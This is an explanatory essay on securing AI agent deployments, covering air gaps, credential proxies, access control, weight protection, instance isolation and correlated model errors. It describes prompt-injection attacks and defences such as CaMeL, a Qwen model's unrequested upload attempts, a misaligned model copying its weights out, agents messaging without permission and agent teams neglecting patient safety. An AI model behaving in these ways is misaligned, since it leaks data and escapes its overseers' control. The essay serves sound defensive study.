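Some of the evidence that this behavior is left over from training comes from other users. InsiderLLM collected reports, going back to August 2026, of Qwen models requesting Alibaba Cloud addresses that nobody had given them. One user counted 16 requests in a session, and the developer of a tool that blocks these addresses recorded 367. The addresses contain dates and request numbers and look like records from an automated file-transfer tool. If Alibaba trained the model on transcripts of agents working inside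 its own systems, the model could have learned that downloads go through addresses of this form. But no public evidence links the storage site in those addresses to Alibaba's known internal systems.

Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report that researchers considered a training quirk more likely than espionage. One initial sceptic read the records that Cohere released and found strong evidence that Qwen can invent suspicious addresses, but none that Alibaba had planted a backdoor.

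Cohere also hasn't established who controlled the storage location. When Franzen's publication, VentureBeat, queried the location after the announcement, the reply was that it didn't exist, though it might have existed during the test. Cohere published no comparison with other models, so the behaviour may not be unique to Qwen. Cohere competes with Alibaba and used the announcement to promote its own products. Alibaba had not commented by 27 October, according to *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), an article on the German AI site KIberblick.

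A leftover from training best explains this evidence, since the attempts are rare, carry little or no data and often go to addresses that return only errors. The cause matters little when an operator chooses network rules because, as InsiderLLM argues, a network policy stops an accidental upload as well as a deliberate one. An allowlist would have stopped this upload unless the operator had its own Alibaba Cloud account and had allowed the whole domain.

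### Air gaps, guards and disconnected clouds

An air-gapped site has no cable to the internet, and staff have removed or permanently disabled the wireless hardware, so a wrong allowlist entry can't open a connection. People still have to bring in software and take out results, so staff have to check those transfers instead.

The simplest way to bring software into an isolated network is to carry it in on a disk. Staff download the software on a connected computer, verify the digital signature that identifies its maker, scan the files for malware and copy them to the disk. They may scan the files again inside the isolated network. These checks matter because attackers have also used removable disks to reach disconnected computers. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged equipment at an Iranian nuclear plant, could spread to such computers on USB drives.

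Operators can move a model's weights the same way. InsiderLLM reports that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 125 billion parameters plus a table of another 51 billion. At two bytes per number, the file would be about 350 gigabytes, small enough for a portable drive. The usual checks are less effective for weights than for ordinary software. A signature shows that the file came from Alibaba unaltered, and a scan may find malware hidden in it, but neither would reveal whether the model uploads test strings to Beijing. Operators have to test the model's behavior, and a test of a few thousand calls could easily miss a behavior that appears in one call in 100,000.

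When data must often cross between two networks, organisations use a guard, a machine that sits between them and passes only information that meets fixed rules. Unlike an allowlist proxy, which mainly checks the destination, a guard checks the content. It ends the connection on one side, takes out the message, and can check its format, security label and signature, scan it for malware and search it for forbidden phrases. If the message passes, the guard sends it over a separate connection on the other side. An early guard from the 1970s sent every email leaving a classified system to a human reviewer. Designers try to keep the part that must work correctly small so that people can examine it completely, as Anderson required of security mechanisms.

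A site with a guard has a connection, so it isn't strictly air-gapped, although people often call it that. A data diode is a stricter alternative to a guard. This hardware lets data travel in only one direction, so a site can receive updates through it but can't send anything back by that path.

Checks on data crossing a network boundary are usually stricter in the direction where a mistake would do more harm. Classified networks let data in fairly easily but closely examine what leaves. Industrial control systems often do the reverse, because a false command to a power station is worse than a leaked temperature reading. An agent on a classified network needs strict checks in both directions, since incoming documents may contain prompt injections and its output may contain secrets. Free text is particularly hard to check, because a list of forbidden phrases won't catch a secret that has been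 reworded. A table of numbers in a fixed format is much easier to check, so an operator can make transfers safer by restricting the format of an agent's results.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer governments air-gapped versions of their cloud services, which run without a connection to the public internet. Customers get servers, storage and databases on demand, as in an ordinary cloud, but on separate equipment. An agent inside such a cloud is still on a network with many services, so the operator still needs allowlists and sandboxes to keep the agent away from data that its task doesn't require.

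Disconnection slows maintenance. Computers can't fetch their own updates, so administrators download each one outside, carry it through the checks and distribute it from an internal server. If they fall behind, the site runs software with publicly known flaws, and an intruder who gets in may move between computers more easily than on a well-maintained connected network. New models arrive late for the same reason, and only if their developers release the weights or agree to install them inside the site.

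Removing network access also ends remote support, so the supplier's engineers can't log in when something breaks. Either the site employs people who can repair the system, or an engineer with the right clearance has to visit. Even an error log may need a review before anyone can send it to the supplier, because it can contain fragments of secret data.

An air gap also prevents the model's developer from seeing how customers use the model. A developer that hosts its own model can watch for misuse, add a filter when it discovers a new problem, or withdraw a version that behaves badly. It can't do any of this directly for a copy behind an air gap. Many customers want this separation because it keeps the developer from reading their data, but they then have to do the monitoring themselves. If someone at another site discovers dangerous behavior in the same model, the warning and any fix have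 to come in through the same checks as everything else.

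## Controlling access to data, credentials and model weights

Network rules limit which machines an agent can reach, but the records it may open on them depend on the credential it presents to each database or service.

### Whose authority an agent acts on

Suppose a billing clerk asks an agent to settle a complaint from a customer who paid the March invoice twice. The agent needs an account on the billing system to look up the payments and issue a refund.

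An AI agent that issues refunds for a clerk can log in as the clerk. This takes no extra setup, and the agent can't do anything that the clerk couldn't. But the agent gets all of the clerk's rights, including those unrelated to refunds, and the log shows the clerk's name whether the clerk or the agent issued the refund. Personal assistants often work this way. Pirch and colleagues point out that OpenClaw-style agents need their user's account credentials and local files to act for that user, which makes them a prime target for attackers.

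The agent can also have its own account. The company can then give it fewer rights than the clerk, follow its actions in the log and disable it without locking the clerk out. But if many employees use the same agent, its account needs enough rights for all their tasks. An employee who is not allowed to open the payroll file can then ask the agent to open it, and the payroll system will accept the request. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that mistakenly uses its rights for someone who lacks them.

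A shared account, with one login for several agents or people, has the same weakness, and nobody can tell from its log which of them acted. If the password leaks, changing it interrupts everyone's work.

Some systems issue an access token that names both the agent and the user it works for. A billing system that receives the token can then permit only actions that both are allowed to take, and record both names. Standards for agents are still at an early stage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for advice on the subject in a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a summary of a November conference session.

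### Permissions by role, task and attribute

Companies usually grant access by role. An administrator defines a role such as "billing clerk", lists what it permits and assigns it to everyone with that job. An agent with this role can read every customer's invoices and refund any of them, even when it is handling one customer's complaint about one payment. Human clerks have the same excess rights, but an agent can go through thousands of records in minutes, and a sentence in a customer's email may redirect it.

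A task-based permission covers only this complaint and expires when the agent closes it. Under attribute-based rules, the system checks facts about the requester, the data and the circumstances for each request. In the table, these rules let clerks and their agents read invoices from their own region and refund up to €100.

| The agent's request | Role: billing clerk | Task: this complaint | Attribute rules |
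|---|---|---|---|
| Read this customer's March payments | allowed | allowed | allowed if the customer is in the clerk's region |
| Read another customer's invoices | allowed | refused | allowed if that customer is in the clerk's region |
| Refund the duplicate payment of €40 | allowed | allowed once | allowed |
| Refund €4,000 | allowed | refused | refused |
| Read this customer's payments next month | allowed | refused, because the permission has expired | allowed on the same condition as before |

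Task-based permissions come closest to least privilege, but somebody has to write a new one for every task. Progent has a language model write the rules and an ordinary program check each tool call against them. Its developers tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, with 35 harmful goals that attackers pursue through planted text. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%.

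Narisetty and colleagues then repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model that they ran themselves. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written with knowledge of the defence succeeded 2.6% of the time. They tried only one template for that attack, so a more determined attacker might succeed more often. The checking program is simple enough to examine, but a model writes the rules, and a rule that is too permissive will always allow calls it should block.

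### Filtering documents before they enter the context

Many companies let a model answer questions from their internal documents. A search program finds relevant passages and the harness puts them in the model's context. If the search runs under an account that can read everything, a new employee who asks about salaries may get an answer from the board's pay review.

To prevent this, the search program needs a record of who may read each passage. When it builds its index, it splits the documents into passages and stores with each one the list of people and groups who can open the original. When the employee asks a question, the harness passes along the employee's verified identity, and the program searches only the passages that this person may open, which excludes the pay review. If several people share a conversation, the program must search only the passages that all of them may open.

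The stored lists are copies, so they can be out of date. Someone who loses access to a folder may still get answers from it until the index updates. A safer system therefore checks the original document's permissions again just before it adds a passage to the context.

The check has to happen by then because a language model computes its output from everything in its context. No step in that computation can enforce a rule that the model may use a paragraph for one reader but not for another. Telling the model to keep the pay review secret is not a reliable substitute, and neither is searching its answer for forbidden phrases. The harness can delete the passage before the next call to the model, but anything the model has already written may contain information from it.

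Pirch and colleagues compare the context to a computer's memory. An operating system keeps each program's memory separate, but all four assistants they examined put trusted and untrusted data in one context. They also warn that sensitive data may appear in intermediate messages, such as tool results, that nobody intended to show the user.

If a company trains a model on confidential documents, such as personnel files, it can't apply each user's access rights to what the model has learned, so anyone allowed to use the model could see some of that information.

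### Credentials the agent never holds

A credential in an agent's context is a greater risk than most other data there, because anyone who obtains it can use it from elsewhere. A credential proxy outside the sandbox lets the agent use a key without holding it.

Docker's *Credentials* describes how its sandbox for coding agents keeps real keys outside the sandbox. Programs usually look for a key in an environment variable, a named setting that the operating system passes to them. Inside the sandbox, this variable contains only a placeholder such as "proxy-managed". The agent's program puts the placeholder in its request as if it were the key. The proxy on the host recognises the destination, writes the real key into the request and sends it on. Some programs refuse to start unless the key has the right format, so the user can choose a placeholder that looks like a real key. The real key can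 stay in a password manager, and Docker retrieves it on the host.

The proxy has to restrict each key to a specific destination. Otherwise an agent could send the placeholder to an attacker's site and the proxy would add the real key. *Tracekit Box*, the sandbox without a network card, adds a key only when the host matches exactly, and only in one part of the request. It blocks the placeholder anywhere else in traffic that the proxy can read, and removes the key from replies, since a service might repeat it in an error message. It also leaves files that commonly contain credentials out of the agent's copy of the project.

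*Tracekit Box* lists the cloud sandbox E2B among products that don't keep keys out of the sandbox, but E2B now documents a similar proxy. E2B's proxy looks up the key's current value for each request, so an operator can replace the key without restarting the agent.

A proxy stops an agent from giving a key away, but not from misusing it. If the key for the billing system permits refunds to anyone, the proxy will attach it to a request for an improper refund, so the key still needs narrow rights. The proxy also does not protect the other data an agent handles, as OpenClaw's documentation states about its own version. Customer records, for example, cannot be replaced with placeholders because the model has to read them to work on them.

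### Private data, untrusted text and an outbound channel

An agent can leak those records even when its permissions are set correctly. Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) that an attacker can steal data from an agent that has access to private data, reads text an attacker could have written, and can communicate externally.

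The billing agent has all three. It can read customers' payment records, it processes a complaint emailed by a stranger, and it sends a confirmation at the end. If the complaint contains an instruction to include other customers' records in the reply, the model may follow it, and the agent's permissions allow every step.

Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft. An agent without private data has nothing worth stealing, and an attacker can't give instructions to an agent that reads no text from outsiders. If the agent has no outbound channel, a planted instruction can still make it corrupt its work or delete files, but the agent can't send the attacker any data.

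Willison says this happens because models follow instructions in whatever they read and can't reliably tell whose instructions they are. The harness joins the user's request, the email and the tool results into one sequence, and the model is supposed to work out which parts have authority. He lists more than a dozen products where researchers had found this weakness, including ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Slack. The vendors fixed almost all of these quickly, mostly by closing the outbound channel.

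Users who combine tools can unknowingly recreate the risky combination of private data, untrusted input and an outbound channel. A mailbox alone can supply all three, since it contains private messages, receives email from anyone and can send messages. Outbound channels are hard to list in full, because an agent can pass information to an outsider by loading an image or showing the user a link to click. An allowlist closes only some of these channels.

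Willison distrusts products that claim to catch, for example, 95% of planted instructions, because web security treats that rate as a failure. Narisetty and colleagues cite adaptive tests on Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, in which attackers who planted instructions in coding environments succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Newer models resist better, but a low success rate per attempt still gives no guarantee against someone who can make thousands of attempts.

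### CaMeL: a plan made before the agent reads anything

Many tasks require an AI system to use private data, read text from outside sources and send information. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., March 2025) is meant to make such tasks safe by keeping untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal for two models with different privileges.

The planning model receives only the user's request and descriptions of the tools. For the double payment, it writes a short program that fetches the complaint, has a second model, called the quarantined model, extract the invoice number, looks up the payments, refunds the duplicate and emails a confirmation. Only the quarantined model reads the complaint. It has no tools and can only return a value, which the program stores as a variable.

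If the complaint contains an instruction to export the customer list, nothing happens, because no line of the program exports anything. Text from outside can influence which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a new one. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) compares this to control-flow integrity, an established defence that keeps ordinary programs to the paths their developers intended.

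An attacker can still tamper with the values. The complaint might make the quarantined model return someone else's invoice number, and the program would then refund the wrong payment. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its sources and permitted readers. The software that runs the program carries these labels through the computation and checks them against security policies before each tool call. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which extends the approach to agents that operate a computer, gives the example of a policy that blocks an email containing a confidential document if the recipient has no right to it. The policy works even if a planted instruction supplied the address.

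Narisetty and colleagues cite results for OpenAI's o3 model in which CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and no attack of the kinds it was built to stop succeeded. They report that CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens (the pieces of text that models process) and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

The score depends on what the tasks require. A planner that isn't allowed to see the data must know its format in advance, so someone must document the exact format of every tool's results. Such a planner also has trouble when the right next step depends on something the agent reads along the way. *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark with many such tasks, includes helpful instructions in the material the agent reads, and nearly all existing defences struggled with it. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that in AgentDyn's results, with every model tested, CaMeL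 let no attack succeed but also completed no tasks. *AutoDojo* left CaMeL out of its own tests on AgentDyn because CaMeL needs someone to write extensive policies for each set of tools.

CaMeL is also vulnerable through the user's request, which it treats as fully trusted. If a user pastes a stranger's text into the request, that text can control the plan.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found another gap when agents delegate work. They built a system in which one agent queried a database of job applicants, a second summarised the result, and a third sent the summary to a colleague. Each agent ran CaMeL. One database entry contained a planted instruction, which the first two agents correctly treated as data. But the summary became part of the request given to the third agent, whose planner trusted it, and that agent also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. The fix, multi-CaMeL,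 gives agents separate channels for sending each other instructions and data. The software blocks all tool results from the instruction channel, and the receiving planner can't read the data channel.

Peters-Gill and colleagues split AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models under each arrangement. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and none with multi-CaMeL. Without CaMeL, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. CaMeL may still be useful for GPT-5.5, because these were fixed attacks written without knowledge of the model or the defence. The researchers warn against reading GPT-5.5's result as general immunity.

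On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance work, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. These losses may therefore keep shrinking as models get better at planning. *CaMeLoT* (2026), another successor, adds temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events, so that software can check a plan before it runs.

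### Who may read the weights

A model's weights may be the most valuable file a company has. Any machine that runs the model has to read them, but people rarely need the file. They can use software to send the model requests, measure its behaviour or start a training run without getting a copy of the weights. Even so, developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own laptops, according to *Security*, an undated talk from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI.

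The research organisation RAND (2024) set out five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*, based partly on interviews with 32 experts. Each level corresponds to a class of attacker and includes the measures of the levels below. Level 1 should stop amateurs. The others ask for more:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | professionals looking for easy targets | all copies on a few monitored systems with access controls |
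| 3 | criminal syndicates and insiders | interfaces that make copying hard; approval by several people for sensitive access |
| 4 | routine operations by leading state hackers | isolated storage; a hardware limit on the rate of output; encryption while the model runs |
| 5 | top-priority operations by the most capable states | a completely isolated network, except for copies that serve users; supervision of everyone with access |

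The experts largely agreed about the lower security levels but disagreed about the higher ones. Some insisted that the weights can't be safe if more than a few dozen people have access. Others thought a limit that strict was unnecessary or unworkable. RAND suggested that better interfaces would reduce the disagreement, because a researcher who can study a model without being able to copy it poses less risk. It considered level 5 unachievable in 2024.

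A year later, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) described how the company controlled staff access to model weights. Employees who needed the weights had to identify themselves with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expired automatically. Because of the second approval, a thief who took over one employee's account would still need to deceive or recruit somebody else.

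Anthropic designed these protections against criminals, corporate spies and ordinary insiders. It placed out of scope state attackers who specifically target the company and insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. Two-person approval also makes theft harder for those insiders, but the company didn't claim to be secure against them.

Another approach is to make a stolen copy useless. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"* reports a proposal to keep weights encrypted until they reach the processor, so that only authorised chips could decrypt them. According to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), chips did not fully support this by early 2026. Memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, still depended on the computer's main processor, and chip makers' security claims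 did not cover physical attacks.

### Limits on outgoing bandwidth

The size of model weights helps protect them from an intruder who gets past the access checks, because large files take longer to copy out. RAND estimated that the weights of leading models take up terabytes. In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems where it stores its weights.

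Suppose a thief copies a file of 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit per second, the copy takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, so the thief could start after midnight and finish before the staff arrive. At 10 megabits per second, it takes 800,000 seconds, or about 9.3 days.

These figures assume that the thief has the whole connection and that nobody interrupts the transfer. The limit gives defenders nine days to notice the theft but doesn't prevent it, and a transfer that fills the connection for days is conspicuous. In *Activating ASL3 Protections*, Anthropic writes that security systems can block such traffic when they detect it. The company called its controls preliminary and expected to lower the limits over time.

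The limit has to apply to the combined traffic through all exits, because ten exits at 10 megabits per second each would cut the time to about 22 hours. A smaller model also takes less time to transfer. The Qwen model that Cohere tested, at about 350 gigabytes, would take a little over three days at 10 megabits per second.

Some of RAND's experts thought bandwidth limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Both groups may be partly right, because the disruption depends on the work. A model's answers contain little data. At about four bytes per token, 10 megabits per second carries some 300,000 tokens a second, enough for a research team though perhaps not for a popular chatbot. Training one model across several sites is much harder under such a limit, because the sites have to exchange enormous amounts of data.

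Thiergart and colleagues accept that cost in their draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants AI companies to be able to reach RAND's highest level by 2028 or 2029. The weights would stay in enclaves, isolated areas within an already air-gapped network. Each enclave would occupy a single building, run only code that staff had tested and signed, and have a physical limit on outgoing bandwidth. Larger transfers would travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this could make training across distant sites infeasible, and speculate that couriers might carry each day's updates between them.

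The draft also counts a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider. It places AI-run experiments in confined environments outside the enclaves, so an agent doing research there has no direct access to the weights. It does not yet include measures specifically against misaligned models, although a limit on bandwidth slows the copying of weights whether a person or a model starts it.

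Bandwidth limits can't protect small secrets. A password fits in a single message, and the idea behind a better training method may too. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five levels to such ideas and identifies 44 ways they might leak. The ideas are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and a thief may need only a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

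## Keeping instances separate from one another

Permissions on data usually apply to one agent at a time. But a company may run thousands of instances of the same model, and if two of them share a folder or a saved memory, a record can pass from an instance that is allowed to read it to one that is not.

### What copies have in common

Two instances of a model share the same weights, but this doesn't let data pass between them, because running a model reads the weights without changing them. The instances often share hardware too, because a provider's server processes many customers' requests at once.

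Each instance has its own task, context and working memory, which consists of the intermediate results the model computes from the context. If one instance reads a payroll file, the file's contents don't appear in another instance's context unless some software copies them there. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents in which each agent has its own conversation with the model and can't see the others' reasoning or chat history, so information passes between agents only in messages or in files in a shared folder.

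### Where information can pass

Saved memory carries information from one instance to later ones. A chatbot can recall a deadline its user mentioned last week because the harness saved a note and added it to the new instance's context. Pirch and colleagues explain that in OpenClaw-style agents, the harness looks up relevant memories for each incoming message and puts them in the model's instructions before first calling the model. If an attacker's text gets into the saved notes, every later instance that loads it may treat it as guidance.

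Anthropic gives each Claude project its own memory. An instance working in one project doesn't use memory from other projects, but it does use memory from the user's chats outside projects, and those chats can refer to the project's memory. A detail from one project could therefore reach another if it came up in an outside chat and was saved to memory there. Switching off account memory on a project's page keeps that project fully separate.

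Users can also turn memory off for a single chat. The instance then neither uses memory nor adds to it, but the chat stays in the user's history, and Anthropic notes that Claude can still find it when searching past chats. An incognito chat never enters the history, though the instance still has access to the user's personal preferences. On team and enterprise plans, the account's owners decide whether memory is available.

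Files and code repositories also outlast the instances that write them. Two coding agents can each work on a private copy of a project, but once the team accepts one agent's change, every later instance that opens the project may read it, including any comments the agent left in the code. A company can also isolate whole applications. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has a service for running models that offers projects and workspaces to keep applications, environments or experiments separate.

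Prompt caches are less visible to users. Many requests begin with the same text, such as a long set of instructions. Providers save computing time by storing the model's intermediate results for that text and reusing them when another request begins with exactly the same text. OpenAI says its cache stores these results, which are arrays of numbers, rather than the text itself, and keeps them for at most 24 hours.

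If customers share a prompt cache, response times may reveal that somebody else recently sent the same text, because a request that matches the cache gets a faster response. The cache doesn't put one customer's text into another's context or change the model's answer. Gu, Li and colleagues audited 17 providers in September and October 2024 (*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, 2025). They detected caching at eight providers and, at seven of those, a cache shared by all users. At least five providers made changes after the researchers told them about the findings.

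Providers now document narrower boundaries. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, organisations never share a cache, even if their prompts are identical, and on most platforms workspaces within an organisation don't share one either. OpenAI doesn't share caches across organisations or across the regions where it processes data, and Microsoft doesn't share them between subscriptions to its Azure cloud. Google Cloud describes its caches for Claude models as unique to one project, while Anthropic lists only organisation-level isolation for what appears to be the same service.

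These boundaries protect a provider's customers from one another, but they may not separate the clients of a single customer. If a software company serves a thousand clients through one account, all of them may share one cache. OpenAI lets such a company give each client a separate cache key, which helps prevent one client from testing whether another has sent a particular text.

Message channels are the most direct route between instances. In the harness that Srinivasan and colleagues released with their study, a settings file lists which other agents each agent can contact. This list covers only the harness's message tools, so it does not stop agents from leaving notes in a shared folder. Agents at OpenAI have communicated without permission.

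Training is the slowest route between instances. If a developer trains its next model on transcripts of earlier work, what one instance wrote can influence the weights that every instance of the new model uses. The invented Alibaba addresses in Qwen's output may have arrived this way. Isolating running instances from one another can't prevent this, so the developer has to limit what it keeps and trains on. Anthropic offers a zero-data-retention arrangement under which, with exceptions for certain models, it doesn't store a customer's prompts or Claude's outputs and so has no stored copy to train on.

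### Customers, subagents and independent runs

How much separation two instances need depends on why an operator runs more than one. Copies that serve different customers should not share any customer's data. An agent that hands part of its task to another instance, called a subagent, needs an authorised channel to send instructions and receive results. Evaluators run a model many times on the same task, and each run should show what the model does without help from the other runs.

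| | Copies for different customers | Subagents on one task | Independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved memory | separate | shared where the task needs it | none, or the same fixed notes for every run |
| Files | separate | a shared folder, or only finished results | a fresh copy for every run |
| Messages | none | through the authorised channel | none |
| Prompt cache | separate, because timing can reveal text | may be shared | may be shared, because it doesn't change the answers |

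A shared folder can make a test overstate a model's ability. Suppose a model solves a certain programming problem on 20% of its attempts, and an evaluator estimates that rate by running ten instances one after another. If the runs are separate, two of them succeed on average. If all ten use the same folder, and the first instance to succeed leaves its program there for the later ones to find and submit, 6.4 succeed on average, and the estimated success rate is 64%.

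Copying between instances can ruin a measurement even if it doesn't raise the average score. If ten instances attempt a task that each would solve 20% of the time, and all of them copy the first answer, right or wrong, the evaluator sees ten failures 80% of the time and ten successes 20% of the time. The unanimous result looks conclusive even though the ten runs contain no more information than one.

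Discussion between instances can produce the same false confidence. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked teams of agents to estimate quantities that nobody can look up exactly, then let them see their teammates' answers and revise their own in two more rounds. The spread of answers within a team shrank by 93%, but the error shared by all of a model's answers hardly changed. In a second set of runs, agents that revised alone improved at least as much. An evaluator who collected only the final answers could easily mistake their near-agreement for accuracy.

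### Why separate copies make the same mistakes

Separation stops one run's answer from influencing another's, but it doesn't make the runs' errors independent. Copies of a model have the same weights, so they have the same gaps in knowledge and tend to make the same mistakes.

Fortuna and Bertalanič collected 2.51 million answers, given before any discussion between teammates, from 15 models of 3 to 72 billion parameters on 529 questions. They split each error into the model's average error on that question and a remainder that varied from run to run. The remainders of two teammates were essentially uncorrelated, so the runs were separate. But for the typical model, the average error on each question accounted for about 91% of the variation in errors. Combining thirty answers from one model reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%, compared with the 74 to 79% expected if the errors had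 no common part.

A simple formula converts such correlations into a number of useful votes. If *N* answers have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent answers. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), which studied voting in competition mathematics, gives the example of eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3, which count as 2.6. Adding more attempts helps less and less, because the total can never exceed 1/ρ, or about 3.3 in this case. At the correlation of 0.906 that Fortuna and Bertalanič measured between two answers from one model, thirty answers count as 1.1.

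Yes-or-no judgments show a similar pattern. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models that checked facts, mathematical solutions, computer programs and the truth of answers. When they ran the same model repeatedly with some randomness, the estimated error correlation between runs had a median of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84. Taking the majority of three votes from one model therefore gained almost nothing.

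Using different models helps, but their errors are still correlated. Li and Hai put the error correlation between openly available models from different families at about 0.6. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On a public leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the models agreed 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On another with 349 models and 12,032 questions, which had more options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

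Models from the same developer or with the same architecture agreed more often in their errors, as did more accurate models, even those from different developers. This suggests that models will not check one another more independently as they improve.

Kim and colleagues also tested what happens when one model grades others. The grader marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. This led graders to overrate models that were less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same developer.

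In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found the same problem in stronger models. The study tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Every model failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), so voting among them could not produce a correct answer to any of the 17. This failure rate was more than twice what the correlations between pairs of models would predict.

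Voting can also fail when some model knows the answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine model judges was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges.

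Shared training is one possible cause, but Fortuna and Bertalanič point out that misleading questions and errors in the answer key would also make models appear to fail together. They flagged 5.5% of their questions as possibly having a wrong official answer, but removing these changed the common error by only about 5%. They also found that mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams of a single model, though no mixture beat the most accurate model.

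The same reasoning probably applies to attacks. A planted instruction that deceives one instance is likely to deceive many of its copies, so having a second copy review the first one's actions may add little protection, even if it runs in a separate sandbox. A model from another developer should be a better reviewer, but it may not be fully independent.

### How authorised teamwork affects safety

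Developers let agents communicate because a team can accomplish more than a single agent, but teamwork can also make the result less safe. Srinivasan and colleagues tested five Claude models, up to Mythos Preview, comparing a single agent with a team running the same model. The basic team had a project manager and eight coders, all working in one shared folder. The coders couldn't message one another, and the manager coordinated them only by dividing up the work and writing instructions.

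In the first task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27 of them. Treating those 27 and discharging everyone else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient, so the agents could not meet both goals. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases that the program caught.

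With Mythos Preview, the basic team scored 59 percentage points lower on safety than the single agent. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. The second task was to build a program that recommended news articles from a set in which the most popular were mostly misinformation. On this task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from the model's overall ability or from its gap on another task.

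Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the social psychology term for the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to somebody else. They had another model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. All three happened less often in teams. Coders tended to stay within their assigned part of the program, even after seeing a harmful result that a single agent would have tried to correct.

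Across all five models, the single agent's average advantage on the sepsis task was 24.1 points, but it fell to 3.9 once the researchers accounted for testing, noticing and fixing. On the news task it fell only from 12.4 points to 10.4, so diffusion of responsibility explains much less there. The researchers observed these behaviours without controlling them, so the analysis can't prove that the behaviours caused the advantage.

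The researchers then tried several ways to organise the agents. In one, a coder was safety lead, with responsibility for the whole program and authority to change any file. In another, the manager wrote a safety document for all the coders before dividing up the work. The table gives the average gain in safety score over the basic team, in percentage points.

| Arrangement | Sepsis program | News program |
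|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with safety lead and safety document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Team with safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |

Combining the lead and the document was the most reliable approach. More communication alone didn't reliably help. On the sepsis task, a group chat raised the score by 54 points with Mythos Preview but lowered it by 3 with Opus 4.6. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help either, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system.

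In a third set of tests, teams of eleven or twelve agents wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. With Opus 4.1, the teams' proposals scored clearly lower on ethics than a single agent's, but teams with an independent ethics lead scored higher than the single agent. For most of the other models, the gap without an ethics lead was smaller. All the models in the study came from Anthropic, and the two programming tasks forced a choice between safety and a business goal (low costs in one, high readership in the other), so the size of the effect in ordinary work is uncertain.

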